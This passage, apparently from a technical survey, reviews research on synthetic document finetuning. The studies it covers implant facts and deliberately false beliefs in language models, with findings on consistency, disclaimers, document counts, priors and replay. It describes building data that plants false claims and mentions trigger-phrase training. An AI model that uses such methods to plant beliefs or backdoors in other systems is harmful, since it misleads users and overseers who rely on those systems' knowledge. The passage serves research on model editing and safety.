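To find out which features of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set. Some documents contradicted the universe context, some referred to the claim only vaguely, and some contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised the set in several ways, each aimed at one fault. Making the documents consistent with the context raised belief substantially, as did stating the claim more clearly and directly. Making them more realistic helped much less.

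The benefit of consistency is what we would expect from frequency matching, since every document that contradicts the claim adds to the count for the old answer. A simple filter can remove some of these documents. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) used documents that treat bears as the world's most beloved animal, and dropped those that failed a keyword check for consistency with that claim. A filter for the Burnham claim would have to be more careful, because a document that calls Starmer the former prime minister is correct and useful.

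Stating a claim directly is not enough on its own. Slocum and colleagues also tried plain expository text, which explained the claim but wasn't written as a document such as a news article or a set of minutes. For the same number of tokens, the documents produced stronger belief than the expository text.

### Variety at a fixed size

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts given to the writing model. At one extreme, the writing model only paraphrased the universe context. The number of prompts hardly affected how the fine-tuned model answered direct questions about the claim, but with more prompts it did much better on tests that required it to use the claim in related tasks and estimates.

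Training a model on forty thousand paraphrases of "Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026" would probably teach it to answer when asked who the prime minister is, but wouldn't train it to use the fact in other contexts. A developer who tested only direct questions would miss this and see no reason to write anything else. A school quiz, a letter to Downing Street or a report from Greater Manchester about its former mayor would each connect Burnham's new job to something else the model knows.

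Varying the type of document is not always enough, because different types can still cover the same topics. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports diminishing returns from adding more synthetic text, and suggests that overlapping topics are the cause. The standard rewriting methods it tested varied the style but left the choice of topic to the writing model, which kept choosing similar ones. The paper proposes giving the writing model a specific question each time and asking for a document that would help answer it. This increased the variety of both vocabulary and meaning, and each doubling of the number of synthetic tokens then raised accuracy by about the same amount.

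The researchers behind *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* used two further safeguards. Each request to the writing model specified where in the document the claim should come up and how much to say about it, so that the documents did not all follow one template. Afterwards, they removed documents with repeated openings, and near-duplicates. To find near-duplicates, they listed every sequence of five words in each document. If $A$ and $B$ are the lists for two documents, the overlap is

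$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

They dropped a document if its overlap with one they had already kept was 0.5 or more.

By September 2026 this was common practice. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes related projects as starting from one universe context or specification, splitting it into explicit targets, and varying the document types, scenarios and framings while keeping the content consistent. Writing the documents in several languages seems to matter less. Slocum and colleagues wrote theirs only in English, and the models' answers agreed with the claims just as often when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

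### Realism, credible sources and technical language

Synthetic documents can change a model's beliefs even when they look artificial. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model how artificial the training documents looked, it rated the documents for many of the claims as highly artificial, but training on them still changed its answers. The revision step strengthened the belief, although it made the documents look more artificial to Claude.

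The choice of cited sources also made little difference. Claude rewrote the finished corpus into three versions that cited well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or no sources. All three implanted the claims about equally well.

This was unexpected, because earlier work had suggested that models learn more from text that looks reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions about famous people, with random aliases in place of their names. They also trained it on statements matching aliases to people. Each statement began with one of two random strings, one used only for correct statements and the other only for incorrect ones. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, where only these tags showed which statements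 were reliable. When they asked questions about the new aliases, the model did better on aliases whose statements had the reliable tag.

The difference was small, and when the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did even better on statements with a tag it had never seen before, which does not fit the other results. The model also learned very little about what an alias meant if the statement put the person's name before the alias. This matches the known tendency of models trained on "A is B" to often fail to learn "B is A". A corpus about Burnham should therefore contain both "The prime minister is Andy Burnham" and "Andy Burnham is the prime minister".

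The two sets of results can both be right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags perfectly predicted whether a statement was correct, and the effect grew as the tags became more reliable. In Slocum and colleagues' corpora, every document supported the same claim regardless of whom it cited, so knowing the source could not help the model predict the text. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that models clearly prefer sources with a better reputation when competing claims appear side by side in a prompt, but that experiment measures which claim a model chooses while reading, not what it learns in training.

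When the update is true, made-up quotations from the BBC or real professors would add falsehoods to the training data and, given these results, probably wouldn't make the main claim any more convincing.

The model's belief fell on some of the tests when Claude replaced all the technical terms in the documents with everyday ones. It fell most when the model had to compare the true and false universe contexts, which are themselves full of technical language. The cause is unclear because this edit changed much more text than swapping names did and often made the documents more generic. Technical language probably matters more for a claim about concrete chemistry than for one about a change of prime minister.

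### Disclaimers and instructions to pretend

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a warning would stop a model from learning a false claim. They began every document with a notice that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarized the universe context and pointed out which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims, which contradict basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked about these documents, the model easily recognized that they were false, but it had still learned their contents.

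A likely reason is that the notice does not change the text that follows it. The document still gives 450°F as the temperature for baking a cake, and training lowers the loss by making that number more probable. In principle, the model could learn to give 450°F only when the notice is present, just as it can learn to vary its answer with a date. But the notice appeared at the top of every synthetic document, and probably few of the ordinary web pages discussed baking temperatures, so little in the training data would have taught the model to answer differently without the notice.

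This suggests that a developer cannot rely on a label to stop a model from learning outdated claims. A model may still learn that Starmer is prime minister from a 2025 article, even if a note at the top says the article is out of date. Slocum and colleagues did not test such notices, and a label that appears only on old articles could work better, because it would help the model predict which name comes next.

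The researchers also trained the model on chats that began with a system prompt, the developer's instructions for a conversation. The prompt set out the false universe context, stated that it was false, and told the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model believed none of the claims, not even the plausible ones. The same kind of instruction was less effective at preventing belief when it appeared at the top of ordinary documents. It blocked belief in the egregious claims and reduced belief on the hardest test, but did not fully block belief in the other claims.

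Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not how it normally answers. Assistants can already role-play this way. In a separate test, Llama gave many answers consistent with the false claims when a prompt told it to pretend, even without fine-tuning, so training on such chats may have had little left to change. The claim's presence in the prompt cannot fully explain the result, because the longer disclaimer also summarized the claim and the model still came to believe it.

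*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a related method. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, and placed a masked block stating the fact before each document. They wanted the model to believe whatever facts the block contains. This worked better than putting the facts in the original model's prompt, but the beliefs held up less well under repeated challenge than those from ordinary SDF. Part of the gap may be due to the number of documents, since the ordinary SDF models were each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

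A developer who wants a lasting update should therefore state the news as fact. If every document began with an instruction to assume that Burnham is prime minister, the model might learn to name him only when a prompt contains that instruction.

### Documents, question-answer pairs and chats

Fine-tuning data can also consist of question-answer pairs or longer conversations, and some researchers have found that these work much better than documents. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with 40 passes through 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports in 2024, after the model's cutoff. The model then correctly answered 11% of a set of exam-style questions, such as what heat index a town in the Philippines had recorded on a certain day.

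Zhao and colleagues ran controlled experiments with Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. They made up facts about real and fictional people, species and companies, and presented the same facts as question-answer pairs, Wikipedia-style articles or problems that required several steps of reasoning. Each format had about 10,000 characters of text per fact. Question-answer pairs were among the best formats on almost every test, and articles were among the worst, even when the test was to fill in a blank in an article. Training on reasoning problems worked best for reasoning questions, though scores on those were relatively low with every format. Numbers were harder to teach than other facts. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the exact figure, so the size of a new government's majority may take more effort to teach than the prime minister's name.

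Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, using 126 facts about events in 2024, such as the Olympics and the US election. They turned each fact into four exercises: a question to answer, a blank to fill in, a French sentence to translate into English, and a text to convert into JSON, a structured data format. After training on one kind of exercise, the models answered direct questions about the facts. Average scores were 48% after training on question answering, 32% after blanks, 20% after JSON and 17% after translation. Most models scored 5% to 10% before training.

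Jan and colleagues attribute the gap to how much understanding each task requires, but the explanation may be simpler. In the translation exercise, the French sentence already contains the fact, so a model that knows French can produce the English without storing anything new. A question such as "Who won the election?" does not contain its answer, so the model can lower its loss only by learning the answer.

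Slocum and colleagues found no such advantage for question-and-answer data. They generated chats in which, for example, a user asks about baking and the assistant's advice relies on the false temperature. The chats produced weaker belief than documents under the usual method, which masks the user's turns and trains only on the assistant's replies. They worked as well as documents when the researchers trained on both sides of the conversation. One possible reason is that the user's turns also contain information about the claim, which the usual method doesn't train on.

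The studies differ enormously in how much text they used:

| Study | Training text per fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jan and colleagues | One short exercise | Question answering beats translation and JSON |
| Zhao and colleagues | About 10,000 characters | Question-answer pairs beat articles, except on reasoning questions |
| Slocum and colleagues | About 20 million tokens | Chats match documents if training includes the user's turns |

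Ten thousand characters of English is roughly 2,500 tokens, so Slocum and colleagues used about 8,000 times as much text for each claim as Zhao and colleagues did for each fact. The comparison is rough, because each claim in Slocum and colleagues' work comes with a universe context of supporting details. Zhao and colleagues limit their conclusions to small datasets and expect different trends when fine-tuning comes close to continued pretraining. With so little text, training the model on the exact skill the test requires probably helps. Thousands of varied documents present the claim in so many contexts that the format of any one document matters less.

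The articles also differed from SDF documents in format and content. They appeared as the assistant's replies to a user, whereas Slocum and colleagues' documents were plain text. One of Zhao and colleagues' sample articles, about a shrub, has more than a dozen figures in two paragraphs, and the target fact takes up part of one sentence. Slocum and colleagues' documents repeat one claim throughout, and their experiments show that stating a claim directly strengthens the model's belief in it. The weak results from dense encyclopedia articles are therefore unsurprising.

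The tests differed too. Zhao and colleagues found that models generally did best when the test resembled the training data. Direct questions resemble question-answer pairs, so they can make that format look more effective than it is. In Jan and colleagues' results, the five models trained on question answering scored 45% to 61% on direct questions but only 21% to 30% on indirect ones, which required the model to apply a fact in a broader context. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on paraphrases did well on direct questions and poorly on related tasks.

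No one seems to have compared question-answer pairs with documents across this whole range of sizes, so the role of quantity is still an inference. For a developer with only a few thousand tokens per fact, question-answer pairs look like the better choice, with some reasoning problems added if the model has to use the facts in its work. With millions of tokens per fact, the choice can depend on what the training service accepts. OpenAI's service for GPT-4.1 did not accept plain documents, so Slocum and colleagues used chats, and the implanted beliefs were among the strongest in their experiments.

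## How much training a belief takes

Slocum and colleagues describe a standard run that uses 40,000 documents for a single claim. Many claims need far fewer, so a developer with a hundred news items to teach could avoid writing most of those documents by knowing which items need fewer. The number needed depends mainly on how plausible the claim was to the model before training, and also on how the model has to use the claim afterwards.

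### Four kinds of claim

Slocum and colleagues sorted their 24 false claims into four groups:

| Kind of claim | Number | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US government dropped the tariffs of April 2025 within days, and they never took effect | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the breakaway LIV tour in 2022 | News reports, but not basic knowledge |
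| Subtly false | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on close inspection |
| Egregious (plainly false) | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science or history |

The groups are based on rough rules about how hard a claim should be to implant, but claims within a group can differ a lot. One claim about events before the cutoff is that Kansas voters approved an abortion amendment in 2022, which contradicts heavy news coverage of its rejection. Another is that Jedek, a language of Peninsular Malaysia, died out in March 2022, which probably very few web pages contradict.

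### How many documents

Slocum and colleagues trained models on sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Each document was about 500 tokens long, so the sets ranged from 250,000 to 20 million tokens. Belief in a claim usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. They tested no sizes in between, so a particular claim might need 2,500 documents or 9,000.

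By 10,000 documents, the models mostly agreed with the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff, both in open-ended answers and in two-option multiple-choice questions. More documents still helped with egregious claims and on a harder test, in which the model reads descriptions of the false world and the real world and decides which is more likely. A developer who only needs correct answers to direct questions can therefore stop earlier than one whose users will challenge the model with opposing evidence.

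These numbers are much larger than the about 250 documents that were enough to train a model to respond to a trigger phrase, probably because each claim comes with several paragraphs of supporting detail and most of the claims contradict something.

Using more documents than necessary can also make a model bring up the claim where it isn't relevant. When Slocum and colleagues cut the set from 40,000 documents to 8,000, both this tendency and the model's belief in the claim fell sharply. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports the same trade-off in models' internal activity.

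### Repeating a smaller set

A developer can also write fewer documents and train on them several times. Slocum and colleagues tested this by varying the number of unique documents while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Their usual run trains on eight synthetic documents per step, so one pass through 40,000 of them takes 5,000 steps. With 2,000 documents, the same 5,000 steps make 20 passes.

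A large cut in the number of unique documents weakened belief in egregious claims but not in the more plausible ones. One egregious claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip parts of their code. Agreement with it in open-ended answers fell from 80% with 40,000 unique documents to 50% with 2,000.

Repeating a small training set saves money on writing the data but not on training, because the number of steps stays the same. A small set also covers fewer topics, which could weaken the model's use of the claim in related tasks, and many passes over it can cause overfitting.

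### LoRA rank and model size

The rank of the LoRA matrices limits how complicated a change the training can make. Rank 1 has only 1/64 as many trainable parameters as the usual rank of 64. Slocum and colleagues found much weaker belief at rank 1 than at rank 64 after one pass through 40,000 documents. After ten passes, belief at rank 1 was also strong.

A very small change to the weights can therefore hold one claim and its supporting details, but finding that change takes many more training steps. Each of these models learned only one claim, so the results are little evidence of how many would fit at rank 1. A higher rank adds little overhead, so there is not much reason to choose rank 1 for an ordinary update. The researchers were interested in it because a small change is easier to inspect.

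Larger models learned the claims at least as well as smaller ones. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Agreement in open-ended answers was close to its maximum and changed little with size, while scores rose with size on multiple-choice questions and on the comparison of two worlds. The researchers suggest that larger models generalize better from small amounts of fine-tuning data. They had developed their procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, which may be why some Gemma and Qwen models scored about 20 points lower on the harder tests. The trend also held in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, where the largest model showed the strongest belief.

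### Predicting success from the model's prior

Slocum and colleagues tried two ways of predicting which claims would be hard to implant. Asking the original model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked poorly. The probabilities that the model gave to the answers in multiple-choice questions worked much better. If the original model gives probability $p_i(F)$ to the false answer to question $i$ and $p_i(T)$ to the true one, then we can write the claim's average prior log-probability over $n$ questions as

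$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i(F)}{p_i(F)+p_i(T)}$$

If the model has no preference, $s$ is about −0.7. If it gives the false answer a probability of 1% every time, $s$ is about −4.6. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that uses $s$ to predict belief after training. For most of their tests, $r^2$ was near 0.6, so the curve accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims.

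A simplified calculation shows why a lower prior calls for more training. Suppose that training can change only one number, the log-odds of the new answer against the old one, $x=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. The next-token loss is $-\ln p$, so a small training step on a document with the new answer raises $x$ by $k(1-p)$, where the constant $k$ depends on the step size. Adding up these steps from a prior of $p_0$, the number of documents needed to bring the new answer to 50% is about

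$$N=\frac{1}{k}\left(1-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}-\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right)$$

Lowering the prior from 20% to 0.5% raises the number of documents $N$ from $2.1/k$ to $6.3/k$, about three times as many. This ratio is only illustrative, because a real model has billions of weights and a claim such as a baking temperature of 450°F also conflicts with what the model has learned about recipes and ovens.

The remaining 40% of the variation has no established explanation. Some of it is probably noise, since there were only 24 claims. Some may come from the quality of the documents, or from how many other facts a claim contradicts, which a two-option question does not measure directly. The fit may also depend largely on the gap between egregious claims and the rest. If so, it would be less useful for ranking two plausible news items.

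*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an experiment published on the LessWrong forum, seems to contradict the idea that unlikely claims are harder to implant. It fine-tuned Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on three false claims. A simple classifier that reads the models' activations scored statements from 0 (false) to 1 (true) before and after training. Among statements related to the claims, scores that were very low or very high before training changed the most.

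The scores for the three claims themselves help to reconcile the results:

| Claim | Documents | 3B model, before → after | 8B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakers use 450°F, frozen butter and so on | 40,000 | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 80,000 | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.94 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 60,000 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.94 |

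The baking claim started lowest and rose a lot, but still finished lowest in both models. A statement that starts near 0 has more room to rise than one that starts near 1, so belief in it can rise a lot and still end up weak. Slocum and colleagues' prediction was about the final level. The baking claim also had the fewest documents, so the prior may not be the only reason for its low scores.

### Events after the cutoff

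Claims about events after a model's knowledge cutoff are usually the easiest to implant, because nothing in its training data directly contradicts them. But assistants often decline to answer questions about such events, saying that they happened after the cutoff. In the open-ended test, Slocum and colleagues saw these refusals about 50% of the time before fine-tuning and 20% afterwards, and excluded them from the score.

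Leaving refusals out of the score can distort the result in two ways. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions. Before training, the model answers 50, and 30 of those answers match the claim, for a score of 60%. After training, it answers 80, and 72 match, for a score of 90%. The score rises by 30 points, but 42 more questions get the new answer, so the rise understates the effect of training. The 90% score also overstates how often users will get the new answer, since 28 of the 100 questions still don't get it. For a news update, the tester should report refusals separately.

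The lack of older knowledge can also be a disadvantage. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trained a model to believe facts stated in its prompt. On egregious, subtle and before-cutoff claims, this model came close to models fine-tuned on the individual fact in some of the tests. On after-cutoff claims, it fell short in every test because its answers tended to cite the prompt as the source of the fact. It had no earlier knowledge of the event to connect the fact to.

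Real news may also be harder to teach than these experiments suggest. The false claims about events after the training cutoff mostly denied that something surprising had happened, but a developer updating a model has to teach it that such events did happen.

### New facts and revised facts

Evidence from commercial fine-tuning services once suggested that revising a fact was much harder than adding one. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) trained three OpenAI models and two Google Gemini models on short questions and answers. The new facts came from news stories of September 2024 and profiles of invented people. The revised facts were changes to medical guidelines and made-up new names for functions in scikit-learn, a programming library. On questions that differed from the training questions, average accuracy was 37% for new facts and 19% for revised ones.

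The Gemini models lowered both averages, since they could hardly reproduce even the training answers. For the three OpenAI models, the results were:

| Kind of fact | Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New: news | Rephrased question | 73% |
| New: invented people | Rephrased question | 48% |
| Revised: medical guidelines | Clinical case | 40% |
| Revised: function names | Writing code | 10% |

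Results for medical guidelines were close to those for invented people, so much of the gap is due to the function names. Wu and colleagues suggest that a medical update often only has to shift the model towards an answer to which it already gives some probability, while a renamed function requires the model to produce a name that is new to it. The tests also differed in difficulty, so the averages don't isolate the effect of revising a fact.

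In the same study, perfect answers to the training questions were a poor signal to stop training. The OpenAI models memorized those answers within 10 to 20 passes, but their accuracy on differently worded questions kept improving for up to 30 passes. GPT-4o mini answered 98% of the rephrased news questions correctly, while the larger GPT-4o answered only 56%, the opposite of the trend with model size in Slocum and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI did not disclose how its service trained the models, so the training settings may have mattered more than model size.

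Newer work suggests that a good part of the difficulty comes from the training method. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) inserted 542 facts about made-up but plausible events of the 2030s, such as typhoons and World Cups, into three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers reached 12% accuracy, while their method, Synapse, reached 65% to 79%.

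Synapse first trains the model on synthetic news articles and then on pairs of answers. The preferred answer contains reasoning that leads to the new fact, while the rejected one contains the outdated fact, made-up information or a refusal to answer. Training widens the gap in probability between the two, so it directly penalizes the old answer and needless refusals, whereas training on documents only makes the new answer more probable. Other pairs reward the model for declining to answer when it has no information.

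Zheng and colleagues also used Synapse to make 100 revisions that contradict real facts. The model correctly answered about three quarters of the questions whose answers the revisions changed in ways it had not seen in training. That is close to its accuracy on the new events, although the questions and the number of facts differed. But when the researchers used fine-tuning to overwrite very well-documented facts, such as the United Kingdom being part of Europe, the model correctly answered only 18% of questions about related facts.

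For each fact, Synapse used about 430 words of news articles and 50 answer pairs, a tiny fraction of the 20 million tokens in a full SDF run. But it mostly tested the model with short-answer questions and never challenged the model's answers, so the results don't show that so little data can produce a belief that survives a challenge.

Training on answer pairs can also backfire. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) tested it on facts that change over time, using models already trained on documents. The standard version scored 0.738 overall, lower than training on documents alone, because most pairs differed only in style and the training suppressed knowledge that the model had just learned. A corrected version scored 0.982 and raised accuracy on old facts from 78% to 95% when the question specified the earlier period.

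*MMKU-Bench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, found that training worked better for updating known facts than for adding unknown ones, possibly because the model already knew the people or things involved. Updating known facts still takes a fair amount of training. *KARLA* (2026) replaced the facts about 400 real entities with those of other entities of the same type. LoRA fine-tuning took hundreds of steps to teach models the changes, and larger models learned them faster.

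The results of these studies differ partly because "revised" covers very different changes. The belief that the United Kingdom is in Oceania conflicts with many facts about geography, politics and sport. A change of prime minister should be one of the easier revisions, because it links a familiar person to a familiar office, and a model has already learned that offices change hands.

### Choosing a number for an easy and a hard claim

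Suppose a developer wants to teach a model that Burnham is prime minister, and a researcher wants to implant the claim that cakes bake at 450°F. They start by asking the original model two-option questions about each claim. Say it gives "Burnham" 20% against "Starmer", and 450°F 0.5% against 350°F. Using the document length, batch size and Claude 3.5 Haiku prices from Slocum and colleagues, reasonable starting points would be:

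| | Burnham | 450°F |
|---|---|---|
| Unique documents | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Passes | 1 | 1 |
| Synthetic tokens | 5 million | 20 million |
| Training steps | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Writing cost | $20 | $80 |

Adding an equal number of ordinary web pages would roughly double the training steps. The developer can save copies of the model after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 documents and test each one, including on questions that use the fact indirectly. If the test scores are still rising at 10,000, more documents are worth buying. If they have levelled off, an earlier copy may do just as well and be less likely to mention Burnham unprompted. For 100 similar appointments, using 10,000 documents each instead of 40,000 would cut the cost of writing the documents from $8,000 to $2,000.

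The developer could also write only 2,000 documents about Burnham, for $4, and repeat them during training. But the evidence that heavy repetition works comes from runs of 5,000 steps, so this might take four times as much training as a single pass through 10,000 documents.

For the baking claim, the researcher should generate all 40,000 documents rather than repeat a small set, since repetition weakened belief in egregious claims. Even 40,000 may not be enough, because belief in these claims was still growing as the number of documents approached that figure. Also stating the claim in the system prompt is unlikely to help, because belief in egregious claims fell when Slocum and colleagues combined a persuasive prompt with fine-tuning.

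## Overfitting and how much old data to mix back in

A finished model trained further on a small dataset may overfit, which means it fits the training documents so closely that it gets worse at predicting new documents of the same kind. It may also forget some of its earlier knowledge and skills. Developers can track both problems during training, and can reduce forgetting with replay, which mixes older or general text into the fine-tuning data.

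### Three losses to watch

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) tracked the next-token loss on three sets of text during finetuning. The loss on the training documents fell towards zero as the model memorized them. The loss on held-out documents of the same kind fell at first and then rose. The loss on general web text rose throughout.

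The U appears because the model learns different things at different times. Early on, it learns what the documents have in common, such as their subject and vocabulary, which helps it predict new ones. Later, the training loss falls mostly because the model memorizes the exact wording of individual documents. This memorization leaves less probability for other wordings that a new document might use.

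The usual way to choose a stopping point is to save a copy of the model at regular intervals and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out target text. In one of Bethune and colleagues' runs, this point came after about 1,800 steps. Training much longer can badly damage the model. When they continued runs to 12,000 steps, one 334-million-parameter model's loss on general text rose from below 3 to above 5. That model was trained without replay on 900,000 tokens of emails from the energy company Enron.

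Synthetic documents complicate this rule. If a model sees each of 40,000 documents only once, every batch is new to it, so the training loss works much like a held-out loss, and the held-out loss may never start to rise. Overfitting is a bigger risk when a developer repeats 2,000 documents 20 times. The held-out documents should come from different prompts than the training documents. Otherwise they may be near-copies of the training documents, and the held-out loss will keep falling while the model memorizes.

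The saved copy of the model with the lowest held-out loss may not have the strongest belief in the new fact, so a developer should test several copies from around the lowest point of the loss curve on questions about that fact.

### A formula for forgetting

Bethune and colleagues measured forgetting in 1,500 runs. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned all the weights on one of 12 kinds of target text, such as scientific papers, computer code or Wikipedia articles. The target sets ranged from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. Replay made up 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the fine-tuning data and came from the original pretraining text. For each run, they took the model at the bottom of the U and measured its loss on general text. This formula fits the results:

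$$L_{\text{pt}}=L_{\text{pt}}^{0}+A\,\frac{D_{\text{ft}}^{\,\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}+E$$

Here $L_{\text{pt}}$ is the loss on general text after fine-tuning and $L_{\text{pt}}^{0}$ is the loss before it. $D_{\text{ft}}$ is the number of distinct tokens of target text, $N$ is the number of model parameters, and $p$ is the replay share as a fraction. The researchers fitted the other five numbers separately for each kind of target text. $A$ sets the overall size of the effect, $\beta$ sets how quickly forgetting grows with the amount of target text, $\alpha$ sets how quickly it shrinks with model size, and $B$ sets how much replay helps. $E$ is a constant amount of added loss.

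Forgetting grows with the amount of target text because the model takes more steps to reach the bottom of the U-shaped loss curve, and its weights move further from where they started. Larger models forget less, probably because they have more room for both old and new material. In the formula, replay has the same effect as making the model $1+Bp$ times as large.

For papers from the arXiv repository, the fitted values are $A=1523$, $B=544$, $\alpha=0.74$, $\beta=0.30$ and $E=0.06$. With 334 million parameters, 3 million target tokens and no replay, the middle term is

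$$\frac{1523\times(3\times10^{6})^{0.30}}{(3.34\times10^{8})^{0.74}}\approx\frac{1523\times87.7}{2.03\times10^{6}}\approx0.066$$

At 1% replay, $1+Bp$ is 6.44. Raising that to the power 0.74 gives about 3.97, and dividing the middle term by this lowers it from 0.066 to about 0.017. With the constant added, the total increase in loss is about 0.126 without replay and 0.077 with it. Replay therefore removes three quarters of the middle term, but only about two fifths of the total.

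The constant comes instead from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Pretraining usually ends with a very low rate. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned at about three times that final rate, which undid some of the benefit of ending with a low one. They expect this loss even if a developer trains only on the original pretraining text, so no amount of replay would remove it.

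These predictions are in line with the researchers' plots. For the smallest model without replay, the formula predicts that going from 300,000 to 30 million tokens of papers adds about 0.46 to the general-text loss. The plotted losses reach roughly 3.2 with 300,000 tokens and 3.8 with 30 million. However, the formula is too coarse for fine distinctions, such as the one between 1% and 5% replay in the example above. The predicted difference there is only 0.011, while the formula's average error for this kind of text is 0.48%, or about 0.013 on a loss between 2.5 and 3.

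The benefit of replay also depends on how much the target text differs from ordinary web text. For the same model and 3 million target tokens, the fitted values give these middle terms:

| Target text | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 0.136 | 0.005 |
| Scientific papers | 0.066 | 0.017 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.032 | 0.016 |

News reports and encyclopedia entries about Andy Burnham are closer to Wikipedia than to mathematics exercises, so fine-tuning on them should cause less forgetting than fine-tuning on the exercises. The first 1% of replay should also make less difference.

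### Testing the 1% rule

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent a model from forgetting its pretraining data. Replay at this level used little general text and barely changed the lowest loss on the target text. The run that reached its lowest loss after 1,800 steps had used only about 600,000 tokens of general text by then. A developer does need enough different text to replay, because a long run that repeats a tiny sample will overfit to that sample too.

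More replay can even help a model learn the new material. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models of 150 million parameters on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the best share of replay for each type of data, the models predicted held-out target text as well as if they had trained on 1.09 to 1.87 times as much target text. One likely reason is that general text limits overfitting to a small sample, which may also be why Sedova and colleagues could repeat scarce text 15 to 20 times in a mixture. Replay helped most when the target text was rare in pretraining, as news from after the cutoff always is. Replay also raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions in Basque by up to 2%. But it does not fully make up for leaving the target text out of pretraining, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026).

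The 1% figure is harder to apply to the models that people use. Bethune and colleagues' largest model had 1.27 billion parameters, and they trained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter. Developers often train small commercial models on far more tokens per parameter, which may leave less capacity to learn anything new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models as they learned Spanish. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but the one pretrained on 17,000 could improve its Spanish only by losing some English, even with replay.

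Average loss can also hide serious damage. Suppose a former minister's name appears once in every million tokens of general text, and fine-tuning cuts the model's probability for that name from 0.9 to 0.001. The model has effectively lost the fact, but its average loss rises by only about 0.000007. Accuracy scores can also hide forgetting, because newly correct answers cancel out newly wrong ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts the questions whose answers change from right to wrong after post-training.

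The source of the replayed text matters too, and most developers do not have a model's original pretraining data. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to write code in a hardware description language. When they replayed another model's pretraining data with the ordinary next-token loss, the fine-tuned model did worse on tests of science and general knowledge than it did with no replay. They suggest that it was learning the substitute text as more new material. The same text did protect the model when they instead penalized changes in its predictions on that text.

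For 10,000 documents about Burnham, or 5 million tokens, 1% replay would be about 50,000 tokens. The usual recipe for synthetic documents already mixes in far more than this, because half of its documents are web pages. But few web pages show an assistant following instructions, so they may not protect the model's ability to do so.

### Replaying the assistant's own answers

Fine-tuning an assistant on facts can weaken its other abilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three assistants of about 4 billion parameters on 9,600 short questions and answers, drawn either from technical documents about energy and engineering or from biomedical articles published between May and August 2026. Across the six combinations of model and subject, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by an average of 45 percentage points. Scores on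 tests of mathematics, reasoning and coding fell by 28 to 36 points.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.4 points. Shi and colleagues scored the test by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options, so the model never had to write anything. A developer who looked only at this test would have concluded that the fine-tuning did almost no harm.

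Much of the damage came from a change in style. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models began to answer everything briefly. Their median response to the IFEval prompts shrank from 190 words to 20. When the researchers asked one model for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, it wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter.

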